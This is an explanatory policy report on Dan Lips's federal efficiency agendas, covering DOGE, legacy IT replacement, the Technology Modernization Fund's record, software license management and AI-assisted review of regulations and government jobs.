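# Dan Lips on AI adoption and technology modernization in the federal government

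## Who Dan Lips is and what the efficiency agendas propose

Dan Lips is an American policy analyst who writes about how the federal government spends money, manages its programs and runs its computer systems. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank. FAI says on its *About* page that it helps policymakers handle innovation well and teaches technologists how government operates. Lips's recommendations on AI and old computer systems are part of a wider program for making government cheaper and more reliable. FAI published that program as *An Efficiency Agenda for the Executive Branch* (2024), written mainly for the president, and *An Efficiency Agenda for Congress* (2026).

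From 2000 to 2010, Lips worked for think tanks, mostly on schools, and was for a time a senior policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation. He worked on cybersecurity and intelligence at the FBI before moving to Capitol Hill, according to his biography from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025). From 2011 to 2019 he was on the staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which oversees the management of the executive branch as well as domestic security. He became the majority staff's homeland security policy director and worked on bipartisan legislation to modernize how agencies manage information security and to give the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity programs a basis in law. He was also the lead staff author of a long review of the department for Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma known for seeking out wasteful spending.

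Lips's years in the Senate explain why his writing since then starts from the findings of government auditors and asks why nobody has acted on them. He seldom proposes savings of his own. In *Legislative Branch Advancement*, Lips (2023) told a House subcommittee that he had seen as a staffer how auditors' work fed into oversight and lawmaking. Three years earlier, as director of cyber and national security at the Lincoln Network, which later became FAI, he had asked appropriators to give the auditors $706 million, an increase of $76 million, in *Testimony of Dan Lips before the U.S. House of Representatives* (Lips, 2020). In May 2024, *An Efficiency Agenda for the Department of Homeland Security* (Lips, 2024) asked appropriators to make the department brief Congress on the auditors' recommendations it had not yet carried out.

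### Who does what in federal technology

Each federal department or agency buys, operates and secures its own computer systems. GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) reports that the government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, with about 80 percent going to operations and maintenance, which means keeping existing systems running. Part of that money supports legacy systems, which are still in use although they are outdated, costly to run or hard to secure.

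The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees the agencies, prepares the president's budget and issues binding management guidance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demystifying the New President's Management Agenda* describes OMB's annual calendar of management reviews in late summer, "passback" in the fall, when OMB returns its decisions on the agencies' budget requests, and the release of the president's budget in the winter. OMB also publishes the President's Management Agenda, in which each administration lists its priorities for running the government. In its budget documents, the White House (2026) lists shrinking the government and eliminating waste first in the current agenda.

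Congress decides how much agencies may spend and on what, writes the laws they work under and holds hearings on the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and inspectors general do similar work inside individual agencies. The post of comptroller general, who heads GAO, has been in transition since Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* (2026), which Lips wrote with his FAI colleague Soren Dayton, describes how a bipartisan congressional commission recommends candidates to the president, who then makes a nomination.

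GAO and inspectors general investigate agencies, publish their findings and make recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to act. A recommendation stays "open" until the agency or Congress carries it out. Some need only a decision by an agency head, while others need a change in the law. As an example of a change in the law, Brown (2026), testifying as acting comptroller general, cited the Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act, which matches a recommendation GAO had made to Congress. Improper payments, many of which are not fraud, are payments that an agency should not have made, made in the wrong amount or cannot document.

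Lips's whole program depends on this division of labor. Auditors have identified many problems, and the president can act on some of them and Congress on the rest.

### The 2024 agenda: what a president can do alone

FAI released the executive branch agenda on October 31, 2024, five days before the presidential election. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q4 2024* (2024) confirms that Lips wrote the agenda with Sam Hammond, the foundation's senior economist, and Thomas Hochman, its director of infrastructure policy.

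They begin with the debt. The federal deficit was $1.8 trillion in 2024, and the Congressional Budget Office projected nearly $19 trillion in further deficits by 2034. Interest cost $950 billion in 2024, more than national defense, and was on course to reach $1.6 trillion in 2034. They call the debt a threat to the economy, through inflation, higher interest rates and less private investment, and to national security, because it leaves the government less room to pay for defense.

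From there they move to the question of who should act. Congress, they write, has let the problem grow for decades, has put off the hard choices and has grown used to leaving authority with the executive. The president, by contrast, already has the legal power to manage agencies better and to loosen many regulations, and can start at once. Their proposals fall into four categories:

1. Cut waste and fraud by carrying out the watchdogs' recommendations and preventing misspending.
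2. Use AI to streamline operations and reduce bureaucracy.
3. Eliminate or simplify regulations, to help growth and bring down the cost of living.
4. Send Congress legislation to save money, improve performance and end or reform programs whose legal authorization has lapsed.

Taken together, they estimate, these steps could save hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Lips published a shorter version less than two weeks later, after Donald Trump had won the election. Trump had campaigned with Elon Musk for a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and Lips's op-ed in The Hill, *What a Trump-Musk Government Efficiency Department Should Do* (2024), proposed five actions for the department's first hundred days. The first dealt with open watchdog recommendations. At the time, GAO had more than 5,200 outstanding for agencies, and inspectors general had another 14,000. The fourth was an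 executive order on AI directing agencies to look for work they could automate and to forecast how many positions that would eliminate. The House Budget Committee reprinted the op-ed (2024), which gave it a friendly audience among Republicans in Congress.

### What DOGE was for, and what it did

Trump created DOGE on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), gives DOGE's official purpose as modernizing federal technology and software to make government more efficient and productive. Trump renamed an existing White House technology office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. Despite its name, DOGE was not a new department, which would have taken an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency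 (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025) notes that the renamed office kept the acronym USDS. Inside that office, Trump set up a temporary organization with an end date of July 4, 2026.

The order required each agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. It directed the administrator of the service to begin a software modernization initiative, so that agencies' networks and systems could work together and their data could be trusted. It also required agencies to give the service access to all their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

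A typical team of four had only one engineer, and most of the work that followed was not engineering. Musk's staff dug through sensitive databases, canceled contracts and pushed for mass layoffs, as The Fiscal Times recounts in *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026). Lips's mid-2025 summary of DOGE's record similarly lists ending grants and contracts, cutting staff and shrinking agencies.

That summary comes from Lips (2025), *Locking in the DOGE Cuts*, his June testimony to a House subcommittee. He told members that taxpayers should welcome the effort. He repeated DOGE's own estimate that it had saved $180 billion, and credited it with showing how fast a new White House could place its people inside agencies and carry out its priorities. He particularly praised three executive orders on payments, which together gave the Treasury more financial control, moved payments to electronic form, and directed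 agencies to share data to catch errors and fraud. These orders were much closer to his earlier recommendations than the layoffs were.

### From the president to Congress

After praising the president's initiative in the same testimony, Lips asked Congress to make its useful parts permanent. He wanted lawmakers to write the payment reforms into law and to strengthen Do Not Pay, the Treasury service that lets agencies check a recipient's eligibility before sending money. He also asked them to work through the open watchdog recommendations and to use the annual spending bills to cut what the government did not need.

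Lips also cited past administrations to show that efficiency has long been a cause of both parties. Ronald Reagan's administration asked Congress to cancel nearly $43 billion of spending in more than 600 separate requests, and Congress approved 36 percent of them. The Clinton administration's National Performance Review did better, cutting 350,000 federal positions and saving an estimated $137 billion. Barack Obama's fiscal commission proposed ways to address the debt, but Congress never took them up. These cases also show how much a president's program can depend on votes in Congress, which fits the second half of Lips's testimony better than the first.

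Events after June strengthened his case for statute. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, said that DOGE no longer existed, and later explained that he meant it was no longer an independent agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by July 2026 officials had reversed some of DOGE's cuts and brought workers back, although an unknown number of former DOGE staff remained across the government. DOGE's final claim was that it had saved $215 billion, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). Early promises had run to trillions. E&E News (2026) reported that OMB's director, Russ Vought, told a hearing there were no plans for a closing report, so DOGE's $215 billion figure has had no final official review.

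Lips published the second agenda in January 2026, between Kupor's remark and DOGE's formal end. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) names him as its only author and presents it as a complement to the 2024 report. He credits the Trump administration with making efficiency a priority and then writes that "executive action is not enough." His seven recommendations to Congress are these:

1. Tighten financial controls and transparency to prevent fraud and misspending. Agencies reported at least $162 billion in improper payments in 2024, of which $135 billion were overpayments.
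2. Review and cancel money that Congress has appropriated but agencies have not committed. The Treasury counted $1.6 trillion of it in 2025.
3. Prevent fraud in programs that Washington pays for and states run, such as unemployment insurance, which reportedly lost more than $100 billion during the pandemic.
4. Use AI to streamline regulations and government operations, including through retrospective regulatory review, which means going back over existing rules to find those that are outdated, duplicative or needlessly burdensome.
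5. Modernize federal information technology.
6. Reform the civil service so that employees answer for their performance. The government spends $360 billion a year on more than two million civilian staff.
7. Act on the watchdogs' recommendations, of which more than 18,000 are open.

Some of these figures, most clearly the second, are totals rather than the amounts Congress could recover. Lips writes that much of the $1.6 trillion could go back to the Treasury, but the two examples in his summary, leftover COVID-19 relief and broadband grants that states did not want, add up to a little over $43 billion, less than 3 percent of that total.

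Technology has a larger place in this agenda than in the 2024 one. AI was one of four categories then, and replacing old computer systems had no category of its own; now each has its own recommendation. Neither executive summary gives a savings figure for AI or modernization. The entire federal technology budget is a little over $100 billion, so modernization cannot directly save hundreds of billions a year. Savings that large would have to come from what better systems make possible elsewhere, such as stopping a wrong payment before it leaves the Treasury or doing the same work with fewer people. For Lips, then, technology is one means to better management, and its value depends on whether agencies change how they work once they have it.

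Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), published the same day as Lips's second agenda, argues that tying AI to workforce cuts made an already difficult change harder for agencies. The paper criticizes DOGE, but its argument is also relevant to the 2024 op-ed, where Lips wanted the AI order to come with a forecast of staff reductions.

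### The limit Lips sets on the claim

Lips acknowledges that efficiency alone would not solve the debt problem. In 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that a sustainable budget would need legislation on federal revenues and on entitlement programs, which provide benefits such as Social Security and Medicare to everyone who qualifies. The 2026 agenda opens with the same concession and specifies the options as lower spending on the major entitlements or substantial tax increases. If better management saved $300 billion a year, a figure within his range, it would close about one-sixth of the 2024 deficit.

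The two reports give different reasons for starting with efficiency. The 2024 report expressed the hope that a president who delivered visible savings would show that savings were possible and might draw Congress into the larger fiscal bargain. By 2026, Lips was making the more modest case that preventing fraud and running programs better should win votes from both parties while the arguments over taxes and benefits continue. He had made the same argument in a Financial Times article in summer 2025, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q3 2025* (2025) summarizes.

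The second agenda depends on Congress, whose inaction was the reason for the first. Lips has some evidence that Congress can be persuaded to act. He points to the Improving Government for America's Taxpayers Act of 2022, a bipartisan law in line with FAI's advice, under which GAO reports to Congress on the recommendations lawmakers have left open. He also told the House subcommittee that members had introduced bills on more than 100 of the 242 matters GAO had open for Congress in March 2024. But introducing a bill is easy, and all 242 were still open. He proposes that Congress pass an efficiency bill every year, as it does with the defense authorization act, to give the watchdogs' recommendations a regular route into law whichever party holds the White House.

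## Replacing old systems and buying software

In the executive summary of his 2026 agenda on the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) website, Lips writes that agencies' inability to modernize their technology has wasted a great deal of money and "imposed real harm," but he does not set out a method for modernizing it there. A few weeks earlier, he discussed the subject with two colleagues on an FAI podcast episode, *The Feds Have a $100 Billion IT Problem* (Hogg, Swarztrauber and Lips, 2025). According to the episode notes, the blame lies with agencies, which often do not understand the software they need and fail to track what they have bought, and with sellers, which often make it hard for customers to leave.

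Those failings arise at different stages of replacing an old system. An agency has to find out which systems it has, choose what to replace, find the money, buy the new system and switch off the old one.

### Finding out what an agency owns

Agencies rent much of their software through licenses, usually priced by the number of users or machines. An agency that has lost count of its licenses can keep paying for people who have left, or buy the same product twice. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has been most specific about this step, in *A Bipartisan Bill to End Unnecessary Federal Spending on Software Licenses* (2025). This is probably the blog post by Lips that the podcast's notes recommend, since it came out six days before the episode and covers the same topic.

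The post begins with a 2015 GAO finding that only 2 of 24 major agencies had a comprehensive inventory of their software licenses. OMB at first disagreed that it needed to issue guidance, but guidance followed after Congress passed a law in 2016, and GAO credits the change with more than $2 billion in savings. A 2024 GAO review still found nine large agencies falling short of best practice. NASA's inspector general found that the agency had spent about $15 million over five years on unused licenses.

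The post's remedy is the Strengthening Agency Management and Oversight of Software Assets (SAMOSA) Act. The bill would require each agency to compile a full software inventory, to have independent auditors assess it, and to write a plan for managing its licenses better. OMB would draw up a government-wide strategy and review the agencies' plans every year.

The House passed the bill in December 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed it again a year later, sending it back to the Senate, as FedScoop noted. The Senate appears not to have voted on it since, and if the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Several technology trade groups back the bill, according to FedScoop, so industry opposition does not explain the delay.

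*Congresswoman Brown's Bipartisan SAMOSA Act to Save Taxpayer Dollars* (2025), published by the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Shontel Brown, cites a Senate committee report's figure of up to $5 billion in savings a year. Each year's savings would be more than twice the total GAO attributes to the 2016 reforms. The individual cases in FAI's post are far smaller. NASA's unused licenses, for example, come to $3 million a year. A better count of software licenses is cheap and worth having, but $5 billion looks like a ceiling, because an inventory saves nothing until someone cancels a license or uses the count to negotiate a lower price.

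### Choosing what to replace

About 80 percent of federal IT spending, or $80 billion a year, goes to operations and maintenance. GAO describes this money as paying for all existing systems, both old and new, and Lips's summary follows GAO's wording. Swarztrauber and Hogg (2025), in *The $100 Billion Question Nobody's Asking*, instead write that agencies spend 80 percent of their IT budgets maintaining obsolete systems. Even a sound two-year-old system needs staff, electricity, security patches and licenses, so the $80 billion does not measure waste, and no one should expect modernization to bring it close to zero.

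The oldest and most worrying systems account for very little of this spending. In 2019 GAO named the ten legacy systems most in need of modernization, and the agencies put the cost of running all ten at about $337 million a year, or roughly 0.4 percent of $80 billion. Even replacing them all with systems that cost nothing to run would barely reduce the federal technology budget.

GAO picked those systems because so much depends on them and because they are old and hard to secure. The main reason to replace them is to reduce the risk of a breach or a breakdown. Larger savings within the IT budget would have to come from the thousands of lesser-known systems or from lower software prices.

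Progress on the 2019 list has been slow. Three of the ten agencies had finished by February 2025, according to Citizens Against Government Waste's *GAO Reconfirms Federal IT Must Be Modernized*. GAO published a new list of 11 critical systems in July 2025. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reports that only three of the 11 had modernization plans that covered all the key practices for success. Agencies had not fully documented how they would modernize the other eight. Lips's summary gives no rule for choosing among old systems, so GAO's list is the closest his program comes to setting priorities.

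### Finding the money

An agency replacing a system has to pay for the old and new ones at the same time, and its annual budget seldom has room for both. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) in December 2017 to help with this. An agency submits a proposal, a board chaired by the federal chief information officer decides whether to approve it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying and property, transfers the money. The agency then repays it, in principle from its savings.

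Agencies originally had five years to repay in full. After Congress added $1 billion in 2021, GSA accepted partial repayment, and in 2024 it set a 50 percent minimum for new projects. Since May 2025 it has again prioritized full repayment. An agency owes the money even if the project saves nothing, which gives a cautious manager a good reason to leave an old system alone.

Swarztrauber made FAI's public case for the fund in *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner. Swarztrauber calls the fund's record "overwhelmingly positive" and cites OMB figures that put the success rate of its projects at 80 percent, compared with 13 percent for large government projects done the traditional way. Lips's executive summary does not mention the fund.

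GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) is much less favorable. By June 2025, the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects. Agencies had canceled seven of these, and another 37 had aims other than saving money, such as better security. The remaining 24 were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion and had so far saved $13.5 million. Running the program office had cost $21.2 million by the end of 2024.

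GAO does not find the small total surprising, because 98 percent of the expected savings are from projects that will not finish saving until fiscal year 2027 or later. But the forecasts are less reliable than that suggests. More than half of the $1.06 billion depends on one Department of Agriculture network project, which is expected to save $579 million and had saved $4 million. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO in June 2026 that an identity-checking project would save $35 million rather than $210 million, because the department was still paying for licenses it had left out of its estimate. That correction lowers the fund's expected savings to about $885 million.

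GAO could compare forecast with result for only six projects:

| Project | TMF investment | Expected savings | Savings by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and Urban Development: mainframe migration | $13.9 million | $48.2 million | None |
| Agriculture: specialty crops system | $8.0 million | $5.2 million | $3.6 million |
| GSA: application modernization | $7.3 million | $1.3 million | $0.6 million |
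| Agency for International Development: network security | $5.7 million | $0.14 million | $0.14 million |
| Labor: labor certificate processing | $3.5 million | $6.5 million | $1.6 million, with more due through 2029 |
| Agriculture: infrastructure and cloud | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $0.6 million |

Of the six projects, only those at Labor and the international development agency had met their savings targets or were on track to. Together the six cost $38.5 million and had saved $6.4 million. But whether a project meets its savings target is a poor guide to its worth. The international development project was counted as meeting its target or on track after saving $137,000 on an investment of $5.7 million, while Agriculture's small cloud project was not, although it had saved more than twice what it cost. Three of the six were never expected to save as much as they cost.

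GSA objects that GAO leaves out cost avoidance, meaning money an agency would otherwise have had to spend. GAO agrees that including it would raise the total, but the law requires GAO to report savings. The fund's acting director, Jessie Posilkin, makes much larger claims in *TMF wants to 'experiment' with its own AI model* (Will, 2026), crediting its projects with a $12 billion return and 378 million hours saved in fiscal year 2024 alone. That many hours is about 180,000 years of full-time work, close to a tenth of what the federal civilian workforce does in a year. The figure is hard to believe unless much of the time saved was the public's.

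Swarztrauber argues that the fund offers agencies a certainty that annual budgets cannot, but the fund's own legal authority has been uncertain. It lapsed in December 2025, which stopped new investments, as Nextgov's *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September* (2026) reported. Congress revived it until September 30, 2026, and then extended it to December 11 in a stopgap spending law, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*, the Federation of American Scientists supports a pending bill that would renew the authority for longer. The fund expects to have about $200 million to invest next year, largely from repayments, but it cannot start new projects without authority from Congress.

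The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would let agencies' unspent discretionary balances flow into the fund. This conflicts with Lips's second recommendation, to cancel unneeded balances and return them to the Treasury. Lips's approach would reduce the deficit sooner, while R Street's might save more later, but only if the fund's projects do better than the six that GAO could check.

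### Buying software without getting stuck

R Street also argues that better funding and accountability will not be enough as long as the buying process keeps agencies on old software. Much of the problem is vendor lock-in, where contract terms, data formats or switching costs make it hard for a buyer to leave a supplier. The longer an agency uses a product, the more of its data is stored in that product's format and the more of its staff know only that product. The supplier can then raise the renewal price up to the cost of leaving.

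Swarztrauber and Hogg, writing without Lips, say that some companies add to this deliberately. Their main example is Oracle. They say its licensing terms are so complicated that agencies fear an ordinary hardware upgrade could trigger an audit and a bill for millions. In his Washington Examiner article, Swarztrauber adds that Oracle and others audit agencies that try to spend less with them, and that an agency can end the dispute by renewing its contract. These are a critic's accusations, and neither article names an agency that this happened to.

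GAO's review of the TMF contains some firmer evidence of a more ordinary kind of lock-in. Agencies used competitive procedures for 154 of the 177 contract actions GAO examined, covering 96 percent of the money, so most suppliers faced rivals at the start. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission kept its existing contractors because they knew its complicated old systems, and Customs and Border Protection said only one company could do the work it needed on its trade-processing software. In both cases, nobody had to plan the lock-in, because the contractor had ended up with the knowledge of how the system worked.

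Lock-in may be costly. Stanford FSI's *How can DOGE fix federal IT?* cites estimates that the government pays two to four times what the private sector does for IT. Taken literally, even the low estimate would mean the government overspends by about $50 billion a year, ten times the highest savings claimed for SAMOSA. The comparison is rough, since few private firms run anything like the tax system or work under the same security and purchasing rules, but it suggests that prices affect the budget more than the age of the machines does.

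SAMOSA would help with part of this, because an agency with a reliable count of its licenses can challenge a supplier's audit and see which ones it could drop. The agency would still face the expense of moving its data and retraining its staff. Swarztrauber and Hogg recommend open-source software, which anyone may use and modify without a license fee, and point out that the Census Bureau built important systems for the 2020 census on it. They concede that it requires in-house expertise, which many agencies lack.

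### Buying AI

AI contracts can create the same dependence, and they also raise the question of what the supplier may do with the government's data. OMB addressed both issues in April 2025 in memo M-25-22, the companion to its memo on how agencies use AI. OMB told agencies to guard against lock-in, for instance by making sure they can move their data and models to another supplier. It also told them to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

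GSA followed around October 1, 2026, with a standard clause for AI contracts. Agencies could use it immediately, and it became mandatory on October 19, while formal rulemaking continued. In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) reported mostly relieved reactions for FedScoop. Earlier drafts had relied heavily on the "unbiased AI principles" that a 2025 executive order requires of the models agencies buy. The final clause drops the list of principles and calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. She also welcomed a clearer definition of the government data that contractors must protect.

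Others still had objections. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content," and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements but warned that several terms could still keep technology companies out of the federal market. That would leave agencies with fewer suppliers and make lock-in worse.

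In his executive summary, Lips recommends using AI but doesn't discuss how to buy it, and the agenda came out eight months before GSA's clause. His concern with tracking licenses would readily apply to AI subscriptions, but M-25-22 goes further than SAMOSA on lock-in because it has agencies address the terms of leaving a contract before they sign it.

### Switching off the old system

Replacing a system saves money only if the agency stops paying for the old one and the new one costs less. The mainframe project at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) met the first condition but not the second. HUD ran important systems on a Unisys mainframe, a large central computer of an old design. It used $13.9 million from the TMF to move them to the cloud, where an outside provider rents out computing power. HUD forecast that the move would save $48.2 million through fiscal year 2029.

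HUD completed the move, and officials told GAO that leaving the Unisys platform reduced some annual costs. But both moving the mainframe environment to the cloud and the transition cost more than they had planned. In March 2026 they reported that the project, which had been forecast to save $48 million, had saved nothing compared with HUD's spending before it began, and never would. HUD may still be better off without an aging mainframe.

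The health records system at the Department of Veterans Affairs is a far larger case. The department hired Cerner, which Oracle later bought, for $10 billion, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Federal Software Needs a DOGE Makeover* (2025), which seems to be Swarztrauber's work rather than Lips's. Swarztrauber and Hogg put spending at $16 billion by December 2025, with projections of up to $50 billion, and say that appointment scheduling still did not work. They blame suppliers that profit from long projects and agencies that lack the expertise to challenge them. By their figures, the money already spent would have paid to run all ten of GAO's 2019 legacy systems for 47 years, so avoiding one such failure matters more to the budget than retiring all ten.

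The TMF is now paying to replace another old system, the payroll system at the Department of Agriculture's National Finance Center. The project will receive $52.3 million of the $83.4 million in new investments that *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported in October. A failure of the current system could disrupt pay for hundreds of thousands of federal employees, and fewer and fewer programmers understand its code.

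AI could help with that shortage. A model can read an old program, explain its rules in plain English, draft a version in a modern language and write tests to check that both versions give the same answers. Posilkin told a conference in August 2026 that AI can help the government move faster through its backlog of legacy technology, but said agencies still need skilled engineers to question the old code and managers who understand how sensitive the data is. She gave no figures for time saved or errors made, and GAO's review of the TMF reports no savings from AI code conversion. Even if conversion becomes fast and cheap, HUD's experience is a reason for caution about the budget, because officials there blamed the costs of moving to the cloud and managing the transition.

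## Putting AI to work in federal agencies

Lips wants agencies to use AI on both their own operations and the regulations they enforce. His most detailed proposals are in the November 2024 op-ed that the Foundation for American Innovation reposted from The Hill. He called for an executive order telling agencies to look for ways to streamline their work with AI, including by reducing staff in jobs that could be automated, and to identify barriers to using it. He also asked the White House to extend the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Regulatory Clean Up Initiative, which began in 2020 and used AI to search rules and guidance for text the department could streamline.

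In his 2026 agenda for Congress, Lips points to states and cities that have used AI to review existing regulations. His executive summary does not specify what Congress should require of federal agencies, so those projects are the best guide to what he intends.

### How an AI-assisted review works

Ohio started early, in 2020, when it began working with the consulting firm Deloitte on a tool to search its laws and regulations for overlap, according to Pluribus News. Jon Husted led the project as lieutenant governor and entered the US Senate in 2025. Husted (2025) wrote that the state's regulations had grown to 17 million words and would take 21 weeks to read. In 2022 the legislature ordered agencies to cut their regulations by 30 percent within three years.

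*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes how STARA, a research tool for searching statutes, breaks a legal code into pieces without losing their meaning. STARA divides the text into provisions and records where each one sits in the code. It then attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions that a reader would need to understand each provision. The user writes a test, such as whether a provision requires an agency to submit a report. A keyword search can rule out some provisions, and a language model then classifies the rest by whether they meet the test.

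Ohio's tool, RegExplorer, looks for outdated or redundant text. Husted's examples include duplicate rules, rules for lottery games that no longer exist and requirements to file papers in person. According to City Journal's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too*, a small team in the lieutenant governor's office reviews what the software flags and sends recommendations to agency experts. Agencies can repeal much of the text themselves, but some changes need a vote of the legislature.

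Ohio's word cuts are easier to measure than their benefits. *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (Axios, 2024) cites Husted's office as saying that the project had eliminated 2.2 million words, or about 13 percent of the code, by the end of 2023. A year later, City Journal put the total at 2 million words and 900 rules "identified" as unnecessary, which is a weaker claim than elimination. It also expected the state to reach 5 million words by mid-2025. Ohio projects savings of $44 million and 58,000 hours of labor by 2033, the equivalent of about 28 years of full-time work for one person. Neither figure measures the gains to businesses, which may be larger than the state's.

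Researchers at Stanford have taken a narrower approach, looking mainly for reports that the law requires agencies to write. They tested their tool with the San Francisco City Attorney, and the findings led to legislation that streamlined more than a third of the city's reporting requirements. They have since scanned 500 million words of law from all 50 states, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). California agencies may never have completed 30 percent of the reports they are supposed to produce regularly. Maryland agencies named 20 percent of theirs as candidates for elimination or merger.

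One report took 3,500 staff hours and more than $870,000 to produce. If an agency had to write it every year, dropping it would save 35,000 hours in a decade, more than half of what Ohio projects from its entire clean-up. New York still has a provision requiring reports on action against "subversive" teachers, a Red Scare measure that the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967. Nobody would object to deleting it, but that would save almost nothing. The best savings probably come from requirements that agencies still obey. Software cannot determine whether those are worth keeping, and some reports that take only a few hours to write have thousands of readers.

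### Where errors enter

Language models are better at finding provisions that fit a clear description than at explaining exactly what each provision requires. STARA found nearly all the federal criminal statutes and nearly all the reports that Congress requires, including hundreds missing from the best lists people had compiled. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on the harder task of comparing the details of labor laws across states. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, was right only 68 percent of the time. In one case it gave the threshold as 20 days in Colorado's statute and, wrongly, as 20 weeks in the federal model statute.

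Newer models would probably score higher, but reviewers still need to know which mistakes they can catch. A lawyer who reads a rule the software flagged by mistake can keep it, but nobody looks at an obsolete rule the software misses, so it stays in force. The most harmful mistake is a plausible misreading that the lawyer accepts, because the agency may then repeal a protection that people rely on. A target like Ohio's 30 percent increases this risk by giving reviewers a reason to accept the software's suggestions.

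The 2025 tests also support a more modest use, in which a model suggests provisions and a lawyer checks them. When the researchers asked for citations, the right provision was among a model's top five suggestions 93 percent of the time, and a lawyer can check five passages in minutes.

### What the law requires before a federal rule goes

The HHS project that Lips wants to extend has had modest results. It led to more than 70 changes to the department's regulations, and its stated purpose was to correct misspellings, typographical errors and references to other rules. A City Journal article republished by the Foundation for American Innovation calls the project a successful pilot and suggests a much more ambitious use of AI, searching for rules that go beyond what Congress authorized. Judges often disagree about whether a rule does that, so a model's answer could only be the start of a legal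 analysis.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, repealing a rule counts as rulemaking. An agency normally has to publish its proposal with reasons, take public comments, respond to the significant ones and publish a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. OMB reviews the more important rules during this process. An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", which easily covers fixing a misspelling but not changing a policy. If a statute requires the rule, only Congress can remove the obligation.

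People harmed by a repeal can also sue. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car-safety standard because the agency had not adequately explained it. An agency would very likely lose in court if its only explanation was that its software had marked a rule as outdated.

AI could shorten some of these steps. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, has suggested using it to summarize public comments, according to The Jackpot's *US Government HR Chief Aims to 'institutionalise' Doge Efficiency Drive*. The agency would still be responsible for its response, and a summary that left out a serious objection could give opponents grounds to sue.

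Husted has proposed a bill to apply Ohio's method to federal regulations. It would require yearly AI reviews and make agencies amend or rescind the rules they judged outdated or redundant, according to AGORA's *Leveraging AI to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. OMB would consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology on the software's accuracy and security. The bill would also speed up the resulting changes, which matters more than the software because the legal process of changing rules takes far longer than searching for them.

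A House version followed on January 22, 2026, the day after Lips published his agenda for Congress. AIP's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026) lists two Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats, a poor start for an idea Lips expects to appeal to both parties. Evidence from the states better supports his view. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an order in July 2026 that drew on Stanford's work, and the Stanford team found that Democratic and Republican states differ only slightly in how many reports they require.

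In June 2025, Lips told a House subcommittee that DOGE estimated it had cut federal regulations by 1.7 million words, the only federal result in his own testimony. The Code of Federal Regulations has more than 180,000 pages, according to the Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2025). At 500 words a page, that would be 90 million words, and the cut would be about 2 percent of the code. Lips did not say how much of the reduction involved AI or how much it benefited anyone who has to follow the rules.

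### Jobs that AI might change

Lips bases his case for using AI in agencies' daily work on estimates of how much of that work it could affect. In the 2024 op-ed, he quoted an Accenture analysis that found 39 percent of working hours in the public sector had "a higher potential for automation or augmentation." An agency that automates a task may need fewer people, while one that augments it keeps the same people and hopes they get more done. Eliminating all of those hours from the $360 billion federal civilian payroll would save about $140 billion a year, but the real saving would be much lower because many of the hours belong to people who would still have jobs.

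In his 2026 summary, Lips cites a Biden-era White House report that "identified how certain government positions could be disrupted by AI," but he doesn't give its title. He probably means one of two publications by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The first, *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, is a chapter of the March 2024 Economic Report of the President. The second, *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, is a July 2024 companion that extends the chapter's analysis.

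The council used government descriptions of each occupation's activities to identify those that AI might be able to perform, then scored each occupation by how much it depends on them. It also looked at how demanding those activities are in each job, on the theory that AI is more likely to replace a worker who does them at a basic level. According to Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*, 20 percent of American workers are in highly exposed occupations, and about half of them, or 10 percent of the workforce, are in jobs that also have low performance requirements. These figures cover the whole economy, so an agency cannot use them to determine how many positions it could cut.

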